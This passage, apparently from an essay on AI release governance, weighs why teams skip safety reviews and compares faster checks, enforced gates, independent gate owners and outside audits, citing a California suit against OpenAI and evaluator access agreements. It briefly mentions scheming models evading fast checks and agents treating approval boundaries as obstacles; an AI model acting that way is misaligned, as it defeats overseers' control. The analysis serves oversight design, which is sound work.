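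Lawsuits can cost more. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his allegation that the attack followed from a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. A suit of this kind comes after an incident, so a team that skips a review and has no incident may never hear about the omission.

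The public has much more to lose from a skipped review than the team does. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a review cost $110,000 and the possible loss was $100 billion, reviews would be worth running even if only about one in 900,000 prevented that loss. For a team that risked at most a $1 million fine, about one in nine would have to prevent the fine. Most of the temptation to skip a review comes from this difference, because the team saves the two days while others would suffer the harm.

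Experience can make teams more likely to skip reviews. If each skipped review carries a 1% chance of consequences, a team that skips one every week for three months has an 88% chance of seeing none. Its members will then believe that skipping is safe, even though the next skipped review carries the same 1% risk.

The formula assumes that somebody does the calculation, but often nobody does. People clicking through their fortieth permission prompt of the day aren't weighing penalties. The team that wants to ship also usually estimates what a day's delay costs, and it has an incentive to make that estimate high.

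### Four remedies compared

A developer can reduce the cost of the check, take away the option of skipping it, give the decision to someone else, or raise the chance of being caught. The first and last change the numbers in the formula directly:

| Arrangement | Cost to the team | Chance of consequences | Size needed before skipping stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review, two days' delay | $110,000 | 1% | $11 million |
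| Automated check, one hour's delay | $3,083 | 1% | $308,000 |
| Full review, with one release in ten audited | $110,000 | 10% | $1.1 million |
| Automated check, with one release in ten audited | $3,083 | 10% | $31,000 |

The audit rows assume that an auditor always notices a skipped review.

**Faster checks** have the best record so far. Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass checks, and since mid-May auto mode's classifier has blocked something in about 10% of their sessions. By April 2026, OpenAI staff were using Auto-review mode for most of the text they processed with Codex's desktop app. People seem willing to leave a fast check on even when they would have turned off a slow one. But the fast checks are the least suited to catching a scheming model, so a developer would still need an occasional full review, as in the tiered schedule.

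**Automatic enforcement** means that the release system blocks any version without its own recorded verdict. It is very good at stopping people from switching a check off. For example, in auto mode, Claude Code ignores any user-written rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code. But the rule stays in the settings file and applies again when the user changes modes, so administrators who want to prevent this have to lock the mode for the whole organisation.

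Enforcement can't make anyone read what they approve. If the check is slow, enforcement may also push people towards shortcuts that leave no trace, such as larger batches and hurried tests. Enforcement therefore works best once the check is quick. A developer could count the edits in each release to spot batching, and occasionally plant a known flaw to learn whether reviewers are paying attention, much as Anthropic's researchers swapped a dangerous command into testers' prompts.

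**An independent owner of the gate** isn't hurt by a late launch, so the two days' delay matters less to their decision. Trębacz and colleagues apply the same reasoning to software. They argue that an agent trained to finish its task will tend to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle, so they assigned approval to a separate agent with no other job. An owner with authority over the rules could also have settled the meaning of OpenAI's disputed clause months before a launch depended on it.

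The gate's owner has to be independent in practice. The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI's own leaders, and it accepted the narrow reading. But an owner who is unaffected by delays may hold up harmless releases. An approver who only reads forms would repeat what DORA found, so the owner needs a red team, or at least the power to send one in.

**Outside audits** make skipping a review riskier, and the table suggests they would help a great deal even if they covered only one release in ten. With the automated check, a fine of $31,000, far below California's maximum, would then be enough to deter skipping. Auditors can also look into shortened tests and convenient exemptions, which an automatic gate would let through.

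Much depends on what auditors may see and publish, and OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are a test case. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman pledged in September.

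An auditor who needs the company's goodwill to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, as Chan's remark about outside testers implies. Robinson came to think that companies need outside pressure, and he suggested that governments could make redundancy an expectation. A legal right of access would let an auditor pick releases at random instead of leaving the choice to the developer.
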